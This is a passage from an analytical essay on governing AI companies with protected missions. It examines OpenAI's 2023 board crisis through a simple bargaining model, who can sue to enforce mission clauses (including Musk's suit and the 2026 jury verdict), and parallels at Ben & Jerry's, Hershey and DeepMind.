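Drift also doesn't explain why the board dismissed Altman. Directors who had come to put profit first would have kept him, but these directors put the investors' whole stake at risk. Fried and Reiter therefore use the case to argue that guardians may do too much. Both views could be right if drift had changed the company but not its board, leaving the directors independent enough to dismiss Altman but too isolated to make the dismissal last.

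Tallarita advises companies with a serious social purpose to "constrain the power of both investors and executives", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). He doubts this will be enough, because investors would rather fund competitors with looser rules. For the most extreme risks, he wants governments to use controls like those on nuclear weapons.

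Gatti proposes writing more specific obligations into companies' founding documents. He argues that giving directors wide discretion works well for investors because directors' pay and market pressure encourage them to seek profit, but nothing comparable encourages them to pursue a social mission. However, the lawyers who draft these documents work for founders and investors, so the public may have no representative. More precise drafting also would not have solved OpenAI's problem in 2023, because the board already had a clear right to dismiss Altman and no clause could have forced the staff to stay.

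*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers changing the incentives instead. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years. But someone would have to measure safety, and some harms might appear only after employees had received their shares. A company could also take out loans that turn into shares if it abandons its mission, diluting existing shareholders. But it would be hard to find enough lenders who would accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

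Drift can also be reversed. OpenAI's December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control fits the theory well, but the company dropped it after talks with two attorneys general, who owned no shares in OpenAI and could not leave to work for a competitor.

### A simple bargaining model

A guardian in this position has to compare two options. If it holds firm, the staff may stay or leave. If it yields, the company survives but the guardian loses the dispute. Suppose:

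- *p* is the chance that most of the staff leave if the guardian holds firm;
- *H* is the value to the mission if it holds firm and they stay;
- *L* is the value if it holds firm and they leave; and
- *Y* is the value if it yields.

A guardian that cares only about the mission should hold firm if:

(1 − *p*) × *H* + *p* × *L* > *Y*

Alder PBC, the invented company from earlier sections, has dismissed its chief executive. On a scale where zero means Alder makes no difference to its mission, let *H* be 100, *L* be 10 and *Y* be 40. The guardian should hold firm as long as the chance of a mass departure is below about 67%.

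Employee shares can give employees a reason to threaten to leave, but also a reason to stay. Suppose an Alder employee has shares that she will lose if she leaves before a certain date. They are worth $2 million if the chief executive returns and $1 million if he doesn't. She has a good reason to threaten to leave, but leaving would cost her $1 million. If a competitor offers her $2 million in its own shares, she gains $1 million by leaving. If enough colleagues leave first, her Alder shares become almost worthless, and her gain approaches $2 million. Each departure therefore makes the next one more likely.

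The competitor's offer can also reduce *L*. If Alder's staff scattered, risky work might slow down, but if they all moved to a company without a guardian, it would continue with less oversight. This may help explain why Toner could think OpenAI's destruction was consistent with its mission and still say Microsoft's offer had changed the board's calculations. A guardian that considers losing the company no worse than yielding should hold firm however likely the staff are to leave.

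Public reasons can lower *p* by persuading some employees to stay, which also makes staying safer for their colleagues. Concessions from the other side raise *Y*.

| Situation at Alder | Chance that staff leave | Value if they leave | Value of holding firm | Value of yielding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few employee shares, no outside offer | 30% | 10 | 73 | 40 | Hold firm |
| Valuable employee shares, no outside offer | 20% | 10 | 82 | 40 | Hold firm |
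| A competitor matches the shares | 80% | −20 | 4 | 40 | Yield |
| The guardian also gives convincing public reasons | 40% | −20 | 52 | 40 | Hold firm |
| The other side also offers concessions | 40% | −20 | 52 | 60 | Yield |

All three explanations of OpenAI's reversal fit this model. If leverage was decisive, the chance of a mass departure was high whatever the board said. If the board's mistakes were decisive, the board could have lowered that chance by explaining itself. If the directors made a bargain, they yielded partly because they got concessions in return.

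Under the model, Altman's concessions also suggest that his side was not certain of winning. If holding firm was worth 4 to the directors and yielding was worth 40, his side had no need to offer them anything, yet he accepted terms he disliked. He may have doubted that the directors would give in, or he may have wanted a quick settlement because each day of uncertainty hurt the company.

In practice, a guardian has to guess how many people will leave, and employees have a reason to exaggerate. Yielding also weakens the guardian in later disputes, because staff learn that threats work. If this reduced the value of yielding from 60 to 50 in the last row, the guardian should hold firm after all.

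### A company with listed shares

This calculation changes when a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, as Anthropic's now do. Suppose Alder has listed and an employee is due to receive 20,000 shares over the next few years, worth $2 million at $100 each. The guardian blocks a profitable product, and the price falls to $70. A competitor offers her $2 million in its own shares, so she would gain $600,000 by leaving. If news of other resignations then lowers the price to $40, her gain doubles to $1.2 million.

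Listing makes such offers easier, because a competitor can look up exactly how much it has to match. Employees can also sell the shares they own without waiting for the company to arrange a sale, so those shares no longer give them a reason to stay. Everyone can watch the share price fall, which could turn a private dispute into a rush to leave within hours.

But employees who have already sold many of their shares lose less money if the guardian blocks a product, and some may care more about the mission. They could threaten to leave if the founders tried to weaken the guardian. At Anthropic, where employees also vote on certain matters, staff leverage could help the trust as well as hurt it.

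Suppliers that own shares, by contrast, would damage their own investment by carrying out a threat. Suppose a cloud company owns $60 billion of Alder's stock. The guardian's decision reduces the value of this stake to $45 billion, and cutting off Alder's computing power would reduce it to $5 billion. To benefit from carrying out the threat, the company would need to gain more than the additional $40 billion it would lose, perhaps by hiring Alder's researchers. A threat to refuse extra computing power on good terms is easier to believe, because carrying it out would cost the supplier less.

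Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and own shares in it. If one withdrew, the other might replace some of the lost capacity, so neither has quite the leverage that Microsoft had over OpenAI. But both could compete to hire Anthropic's staff. A guardian that expects a serious dispute can prepare by agreeing on a successor, finding other sources of computing power and deciding what it can tell employees.

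### What one case can establish

OpenAI's crisis shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive does not guarantee that the dismissal will last, and that guardians do sometimes use their powers. It cannot show how often guardians lose such disputes. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) cites Altman's return as evidence that governance arrangements open to pressure or capture "are not institutionally sound". But almost every arrangement is open to some pressure, and one defeat does not show how much a well-prepared guardian could withstand.

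The causes are also difficult to separate because they were all present at once. OpenAI had a popular chief executive, valuable employee shares, a partner ready to hire everyone and a board that explained almost nothing. Removing any one of these might have changed the result. The case is famous because it went so publicly wrong, while quieter uses of a guardian's power attract less attention. For example, OpenAI's safety committee later requested delays to model releases, apparently without resistance.

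The witnesses' accounts also need some caution, because each witness chose the explanation that was kinder to their own side. Toner emphasized Microsoft's offer, which makes the board's retreat easier to excuse. Nadella called the board "amateur city", which draws attention away from Microsoft's part in the outcome. Both explanations may still be right.

Better evidence could help to distinguish the explanations:

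| Possible finding | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of OpenAI employees had accepted written job offers from Microsoft by November 21 | Leverage |
| Employees who heard the full complaints against Altman were much less likely to sign the letter | The board's mistakes |
| The directors had agreed on minimum terms before they discussed his return | A bargain |
| A well-prepared guardian elsewhere lost to a similar threat | Leverage |
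| Employees without shares supported guardians more often than employees with shares | Amoral drift |

In OpenAI's case, board records and Microsoft's hiring files might settle how many people were ready to leave and what the directors asked for. They could not show what the staff would have done if the board had given its reasons on the first day.

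## Who can enforce a mission clause in court

The dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal ended within five days, too quickly for a court to play any part. A slower departure from a company's mission could reach court, but only if someone has both the legal right to sue, called standing, and a reason to do so. The people an AI company's mission is meant to protect usually lack standing, despite having a strong reason to sue. Shareholders may have standing, but they often gain when the company puts profit first.

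### Shareholders

Section 367 of the Delaware Code limits who may sue a public benefit corporation (PBC) for failing to balance profit against its mission. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Ordinary companies have no minimum holding for derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook. Section 367 used to mention only derivative suits, as the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) shows, but it now covers every kind of action to enforce the balancing duty.

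Listing a company's shares therefore makes it far easier for shareholders to qualify. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, judging by its Public Benefit Fund's stake. At the listing price of $83, 2% of them would be worth about $28 billion, but an investor needs only about 24,100 shares to reach $2 million. OpenAI is still private, and a 2% stake would be worth about $15 billion at its September 2026 valuation. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each own far more than 2%, but most employees and small investors could sue only as part of a large group.

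Section 367's threshold is based on shares, not votes, so Amazon and Google could qualify to sue with their non-voting Anthropic stock. Anthropic's trust could not qualify alone, because it owns a single share with no financial rights. But the threshold applies only to suits about balancing, so if Anthropic took away the trust's right to elect directors, the trust could presumably sue to defend its own share.

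The larger problem is that shareholders may have little motive to enforce the mission. Suppose Alder PBC, the invented company from earlier sections, has listed its shares and releases a harmful product that raises their price from $100 to $120. An investor with 20,000 shares has just enough to sue, but the release has made her $400,000 richer. She would have to pay lawyers to undo her own gain. Shareholders are more likely to sue directors for giving up too much profit for the mission than for neglecting it.

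A campaign group could buy $2 million of shares so that it could sue to enforce the mission. It would need to buy them in advance, because the plaintiff in a derivative suit must normally have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision.

### The public, trustees and attorneys general

Members of the public cannot sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its mission, because the directors owe them no duty. Someone injured by a product might sue the company under other laws, but she would have to prove her own injury, and the court would not decide whether the company had followed its mission.

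A purpose trust depends on the parties its agreement allows to enforce it. At Anthropic, these are the company and some long-standing shareholders, who have little financial reason to complain if the trustees are lax.

A state attorney general can enforce a charity's mission. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Others can ask an attorney general to act but cannot compel it. Public Citizen wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware and California asking them to reject OpenAI's restructuring, and a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025.

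An attorney general can also let a private person, called a relator, bring a case in the state's name. Elon Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who also worked for Musk, applied to California for this status. The attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk therefore had to rely on whatever rights he had as a donor.

### Musk's claims against OpenAI

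Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in February 2018, founded the competitor xAI in 2023, and sued in federal court in California in August 2024. The defendants included Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft.

The main claim was breach of a charitable trust. Such a trust can arise without a formal trust document if someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose and shows an intention to bind the recipient to it. Musk said he gave on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would make its technology open source, meaning free for others to use and adapt. He argued that OpenAI broke both conditions by becoming a closed, profit-seeking business.

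The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, January 15, 2026) sets out the evidence on both sides. After creating its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Investors and employees could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got a share of what remained. In early 2022, Altman shared plans for another restructuring with Microsoft. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control, which OpenAI did not publicly propose until almost three years later.

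Brockman's private notes also helped Musk. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that he supported the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". In 2018, Microsoft's Kevin Scott asked colleagues whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

Other evidence suggested that Musk did know, or would not have minded. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither message and kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

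### The injunction ruling of March 2025

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control before a trial. To get one, he had to show he would probably win. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on March 4, 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called whether Musk's gifts had created a trust "a toss-up".

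Courthouse News reported that Musk had a series of emails but no contract or gift document setting out conditions. The emails contained some evidence that OpenAI had sought his money on particular terms, but not enough for an injunction. His case might have been much stronger if a lawyer had put those terms in a formal document in 2015.

The judge still warned OpenAI in the ruling that "significant and irreparable harm" follows when the public's money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit, Local News Matters reported. She added that if a trust existed, the balance of fairness would favor Musk, and she offered him an early trial on the issue. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, took this as a signal that the objection could succeed if someone with a clear right to sue raised it.

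The two attorneys general had such a right, and OpenAI dropped its plan two months later after talks with them. The ruling may have strengthened their position, though it is unclear how much. OpenAI had responded to the ruling by calling Musk's lawsuit "cynically self-serving" and insisting that the new structure would strengthen the nonprofit.

### Who had the right to sue

Musk and Zilis also tried to sue on OpenAI's behalf, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching their duties to the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, rejected this claim because Musk and Zilis had already left the nonprofit's board and so lacked standing. She also denied former OpenAI employees' request to file a brief, because their draft made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions.

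The May 1, 2025 order also dismissed other claims in Musk's suit against OpenAI, including breach of an express contract, because his emails did not amount to one. It also dismissed his claim that OpenAI's public statements, some of which he had helped write, were false advertising. His claim for breach of a charitable trust survived.

OpenAI (2025) argued in a motion for judgment without a trial that a donor had no right to enforce such a trust. The 1959 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, gave this argument some support. It said that creating a charitable trust does not by itself give a person the right to sue to enforce it. But the 2012 edition lists the trust's creator among those who can sue.

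The judge sided with Musk in January 2026. She relied partly on *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 case in which the California Supreme Court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charity to sue. Until then, only the attorney general could sue, and the court was concerned about the practical difficulties of relying on one official. In a 2005 case, a court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, when it failed to appoint someone qualified to the professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded.

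OpenAI also argued that Musk lost any interest in his money when he sent it through intermediaries, including charitable funds at Vanguard and Fidelity that legally owned it once he had paid it in. The judge disagreed because he had kept the right to advise the funds where to send it, and they had followed his advice. OpenAI further argued that a California law on who may sue did not apply to a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. The judge held that it did, because OpenAI had its main office, activities and charitable assets in California.

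The judge left it to the trial to determine whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. A donation can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, even one the charity already pursues, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes.

### The trial and verdict of 2026

By the time the trial began in Oakland in April, Musk's case focused on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense). Fortune (2026) reported that the jury would only advise the judge, who would make the final decision. A second phase would deal with remedies.

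The case never got that far because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The nine jurors reached their verdict on May 18, after three weeks of trial and about two hours of deliberation. The judge adopted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims.

The time limits for suing are three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. Each period begins when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Because Musk sued in August 2024, he needed to show that he could not have known enough to sue before August 2021 for the first claim, or August 2022 for the second. He said OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. The jury found that he knew of the restructuring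 plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because what he knew and when is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying there was so much evidence for the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

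### What the case decided and left open

The verdict form covered only time limits, The Decoder (2026) reported, so the jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, correctly told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", which also means that Musk has no finding in his favor.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can former directors sue on the nonprofit's behalf? | No |
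| Can a donor sue to enforce conditions on a gift? | Yes, according to the trial judge |
| Did Musk sue in time? | No |
| Did his gifts carry binding conditions? | Open |
| Did OpenAI break those conditions? | Open |
| Did OpenAI's leaders enrich themselves unjustly? | Open |
| Does the structure of October 2025 serve the nonprofit's mission? | Open |

The ruling on donors could help others who want to enforce a California charity's promises, but it comes from a single trial judge, and other judges need not follow it. It is also of little use at a company that never took donations, such as Anthropic, which raised its money by selling shares to investors.

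The time limit is a particular problem for mission clauses because companies tend to abandon missions gradually. A donor who sued OpenAI in 2019, when it had a profit cap and a nonprofit in control, would have struggled to show that anything had gone badly wrong, but by 2024 the time limit had passed. A plaintiff has to sue when the breach is clear enough to prove but still recent enough to challenge, and people inside the company know much more than outsiders about when that is.

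Musk's motives were also mixed. He had a reason to spend heavily on the case partly because he owned a competitor, xAI. That also made him a less than ideal enforcer, because a remedy that weakened OpenAI might have helped xAI whether or not it helped the public.

### What the attorneys general can do

Attorneys general would start from a better position than Musk. They do not need to prove that a donor attached conditions to a gift, because OpenAI's nonprofit is bound by its own charter and has given them written commitments. The verdict also does not settle whether they would be too late to sue, because the jury considered only what Musk knew.

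If OpenAI broke its agreement with the California Attorney General, the state could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where both sides have agreed to resolve it. The state could ask a judge to order the nonprofit to comply, for example by restoring powers it had taken from its safety committee. The agreement sets no penalties, so the state would have to persuade the judge that a particular remedy was right. It would also have to act through the nonprofit, because the for-profit company is not a party to the agreement.

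California could also revive its objection to the restructuring itself. It agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing important, and it reserved all its other rights. But a judge would hesitate to undo a restructuring after investors had spent billions of dollars relying on it, so an order to correct one breach is more realistic.

Delaware could sue over the similar commitments it obtained. Both states' attorneys general have said they will keep watch. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

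The officials' first problem is learning of a breach in time to stop it. OpenAI must notify them before it changes its mission or who controls the company, but not before it releases a model. If it released one despite the safety committee's objection, the officials might learn of it at their next quarterly meeting or from the news. A court could punish the breach or prevent another, but it could not take back information users had already obtained from the model.

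Reviewing a complicated deal also takes time and money. Delaware's review of the restructuring lasted more than a year and required outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. The next major change might come with 21 days' notice, which leaves very little time to build a case against one of the world's most valuable companies.

Attorneys general also have other interests to consider. California's agreement notes that OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and contributes more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy. It also makes OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California subject to the directors' other duties. An official who pushed the company too hard could face political blame if it left.

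OpenAI may also try to change its undertakings instead of breaking them. Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was hurting a stock market listing. If they agreed, the original terms they changed could no longer be enforced, and the public could object only by petition or at the next election.

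Officials can enforce specific promises much more easily than good judgment. Even if a court orders OpenAI's nonprofit to keep a safety committee, it cannot make the committee's members skeptical. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) cites experts who said there are many ways the for-profit company could end up in charge despite the nonprofit's formal control.

### How courts review a board's balancing

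A shareholder who meets the threshold in Section 367 still has to overcome the statute's lenient test for decisions by informed directors without conflicts of interest. A board that read a safety report, discussed it for an hour and chose profit would probably pass that test.

The statute protects directors in two further ways. First, owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over how to balance profit and mission, so a director with $50 million of stock can vote for a lucrative release and usually still count as disinterested. Second, if directors without a conflict fail to balance the two properly, the law does not treat this as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so. Delaware lets companies free their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty, so a successful plaintiff might get a court order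 but no money from the directors.

*Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which held in July 2026 that balancing is compulsory, should help a plaintiff suing a board that ignored the mission. It helps less if the board considered the mission but gave it little weight, because the statute leaves the weighing to the directors.

### Clauses that permit and clauses that compel

A charter can demand more than balancing. Suppose Alder's testers report that its new model gives useful help to people who want to attack power grids. Fixing the problem would take three months and cost $40 million in lost sales. The safety committee objects to a release, but the board reads the report, hears both sides and votes 3–2 to release the model at once. Whether this breaches Alder's charter depends on its wording:

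| Clause in Alder's charter | Does the release breach it? | What a plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|---|
| "The directors *may* put safety ahead of shareholders' returns." | No | Nothing would be enough |
| "On safety matters, the directors *shall* consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns." | Yes, if the $40 million influenced them | The directors' reasons |
| "The company *shall not* release a model while its safety committee objects." | Yes | The objection and the release |

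If directors want to delay, the first clause still protects them from shareholders who complain about the $40 million. But nobody can use it to make unwilling directors delay.

The second clause resembles the one in OpenAI's charter. This clause makes a difference if the minutes show that directors discussed missing a revenue target. But careful directors would give other reasons, such as that an early release would help power companies find their own weaknesses, or that Alder must stay ahead of less responsible competitors to fulfil its mission. A judge with no technical training would find it hard to establish that they were insincere.

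The third clause is the easiest to enforce, because the directors' reasons are irrelevant, but it is also the least flexible. If the committee were wrong, or one of its members refused to withdraw a foolish objection, Alder would lose $40 million for nothing. OpenAI's safety committee has a similar power to halt a release, though part of its authority comes from a contract rather than the company's charter.

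Section 367 and the lenient test both refer to the statutory duty to balance, so a court might decide that neither applies to the second and third clauses. That would let a shareholder with one share sue. But Alder's shareholders gained $40 million from the breach, so they may have little reason to sue. Its founders would do better to give the trust an express right to seek a court order and to make the company pay the trust's legal costs.

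## Evidence from other companies with protected missions

Like OpenAI's nonprofit, the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's lost a fight it had the legal right to start. The company's owner had promised never to remove the board, but by early 2026 all of its independent directors were gone. Hershey, DeepMind and xAI provide evidence about other kinds of protection.

| Company | Protected right | Who could override it | Pressure | Result |
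|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors oversaw the social mission and chose their successors | Nobody, under the merger agreement | Boycotts and investor anger from 2021 | The owner changed the eligibility rules and the directors left |
| Hershey | A charitable trust held most of the votes | The trustees could sell; a court could stop them | The trustees wanted to diversify in 2002 | The attorney general went to court and the trustees gave up |
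| DeepMind | None that bound its owner; its founders wanted legal independence | Google, the owner | Google had paid for the research | Google refused in 2021 |
| xAI | Public benefit corporation (PBC) status | Its shareholders | None publicly known | xAI dropped the status by May 2024 |

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To win the deal, it agreed to give the subsidiary an 11-seat board, with nine seats for independent directors who would elect their own successors. These directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that damaged the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

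The merger agreement let Unilever remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), one side's brief in a continuing lawsuit, quotes Unilever's former chief counsel on how long this limit would last: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

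For two decades, the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories by letting its Israeli licensee's contract expire at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing sales based on location, and Fried and Reiter argue that leaving the territories would therefore have meant leaving Israel altogether.

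At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who was buying Unilever shares, urged its chief executive to end the boycott and later joined its board. In June 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. This left the independent directors unable to stop the sales they had tried to end.

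The directors sued, and in a settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect their authority. They sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and donations to human rights groups. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably in refusing to approve one set of donations.

The foundation's brief also alleges that a Unilever executive told the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's in 2024 to "fix your board" or lose his job. It further alleges that Unilever offered the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, a prominent role at a nonprofit if she resigned and the directors dropped their lawsuit. Unilever has denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said that the chief executive left voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Whether or not these allegations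 are true, the merger agreement left the directors dependent on a chief executive whom Unilever could replace.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and Fried and Reiter report that the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by late January, six of the board's eight members had left and the other two had links to the parent company.

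Magnum and Unilever argue that they amended the bylaws lawfully. The former directors reply that disqualifying a director amounts to removal. The dispute resembles the Delaware merger cases, in which a company avoided a protective clause by using a different procedure. Here, the merger agreement forbade removal but did not mention new eligibility rules. A better clause would have required the independent directors' consent to any change in who could serve, how long they could serve or how many had to attend a meeting.

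On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The merger agreement had made the independent directors custodians of the company's mission, but Castel held that it gave neither them nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, a right to sue on the company's behalf. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively". He let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules, so no court has yet decided whether Magnum's method was lawful.

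Five days after the ruling, Magnum's subsidiary Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance the merger agreement required. In September, Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior, Claims Journal reported. Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

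The lawsuit over the board was still ongoing on December 1, when Brady (2026) reported in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that the foundation planned to close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum called the foundation's account a "mischaracterization". Ben & Jerry's sales had grown 9% that year. A founder with a famous name can keep some leverage after the guardians have lost their seats. Cohen has no formal role, but the chief executive still meets him for breakfast every six to eight weeks and has to deal with the effects of his campaigning.

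BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that a group of Magnum shareholders asked how the company would preserve the independence of Ben & Jerry's board, arguing that the conflict could damage the brand's value. Customers may buy Ben & Jerry's partly for its politics, so a board that protects its mission can also protect its sales.

### The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic

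Fried and Reiter present Ben & Jerry's as a warning for AI companies in a paper that Fortune reported on in June 2026. They use the term "double trouble" for cases in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. In the Ben & Jerry's case, Unilever lost market value and the Israeli sales became permanent. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the failed dismissal of Sam Altman at OpenAI.

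They considered Anthropic safer for investors because its trustees may take profit into account and have fewer vetoes than OpenAI's Foundation, and because a supermajority of investors could override them. The paper came out in May 2026, before Anthropic's listing apparently took the override away from outside investors. Even so, Fried told Gioino that needing the trustees' agreement could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

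The evidence that Ben & Jerry's guardians harmed investors is weaker than it looks. Fried and Reiter put the fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion over a very short period, while Gioino gives $20 billion to $26 billion over several months. But Unilever also published disappointing results around the time of the boycott announcement. In early 2022, while investors were still reacting to the boycott, they also disliked Unilever's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. Neither figure separates the boycott's effect from the effects of these other events.

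The claim that the guardians defeated their own mission is stronger, although the two boards failed for different reasons. Ben & Jerry's directors had limited powers, and Unilever controlled the business, so it could transfer the rights they wanted to withhold. More legal authority might have let their decision stand, but OpenAI's directors already had all the authority they needed. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

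The two sides also disagree about whether the Israel decision served the mission. Fried and Reiter say it did not, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and charity, and its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". The foundation points out in its brief that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. A mission that covers "eliminating injustices" gives its guardians wide discretion to choose causes the founders never discussed, and a mission of "humanity's long-term benefit" gives them at least as much.

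Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat the crisis of 2023 soon, but they expect the risk to grow as directors are replaced and circumstances change. The history of Ben & Jerry's supports this view, since its arrangement worked tolerably for its first 20 years. That history supports their case for an override less clearly. Without an override, Unilever needed more than four years, several lawsuits and a spin-off to remove the directors. An override would have been much cheaper for investors, but Unilever might also have used it to abolish the board in 2008, when the board opposed closing the factory.

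Some founders seem to have decided against guardians after the OpenAI crisis. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both took part in the crisis, later started AI companies without guardians.

### Hershey and the attorney general

The danger at Hershey came from its own guardian, the Milton Hershey School Trust, which controls the chocolate maker and pays for a school for children in need. In 2002 the trust held about 77% of the votes, and more than half of its wealth was in Hershey shares. That July, the trustees decided to look for a buyer for the company so that they could spread the school's money across other investments.

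The people of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general and a candidate for governor, asked a local court to stop the sale. On September 4 the court temporarily barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale. The chewing gum company Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion, but on September 17 the trustees voted 10–7 to reject it and keep their shares. Pennsylvania soon changed its law so that trustees in their position had to consider the local community and notify the attorney general before selling control.

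Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated the cost of Fisher's intervention. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the possible sale and fell to $65 when the trustees abandoned it. Klick and Sitkoff calculated that Fisher's effort to protect the town cost shareholders as a whole about $2.7 billion. By their account, about $850 million of that loss fell on the trust, a charity for children that Fisher's job was to protect.

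Supporters of the intervention can reply that share prices do not measure lost jobs or the school's ties to the town. The case still shows that an attorney general can, within weeks, stop a guardian from giving up control. That matters for OpenAI, whose Foundation can also vote to give up its control. But Fisher had the support of a large and angry local public and an election in two months, and an official opposing a change at OpenAI might have neither.

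The trust still controls Hershey, with roughly 80% of the votes. Fried and Reiter consider Hershey a poor guide to OpenAI's future because the trustees have a duty to raise money for the school. They can do that only if Hershey is profitable, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders.

### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders sought legal protection after selling their company. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board for its technology. The founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent structure, including one like those nonprofits use, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

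Google had little reason to agree. It owned DeepMind outright and had covered its losses for years, writing off a £1.1 billion loan in 2019 alone. The founders could have threatened to leave, but a new laboratory would have needed another rich backer. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, moving it further from independence.

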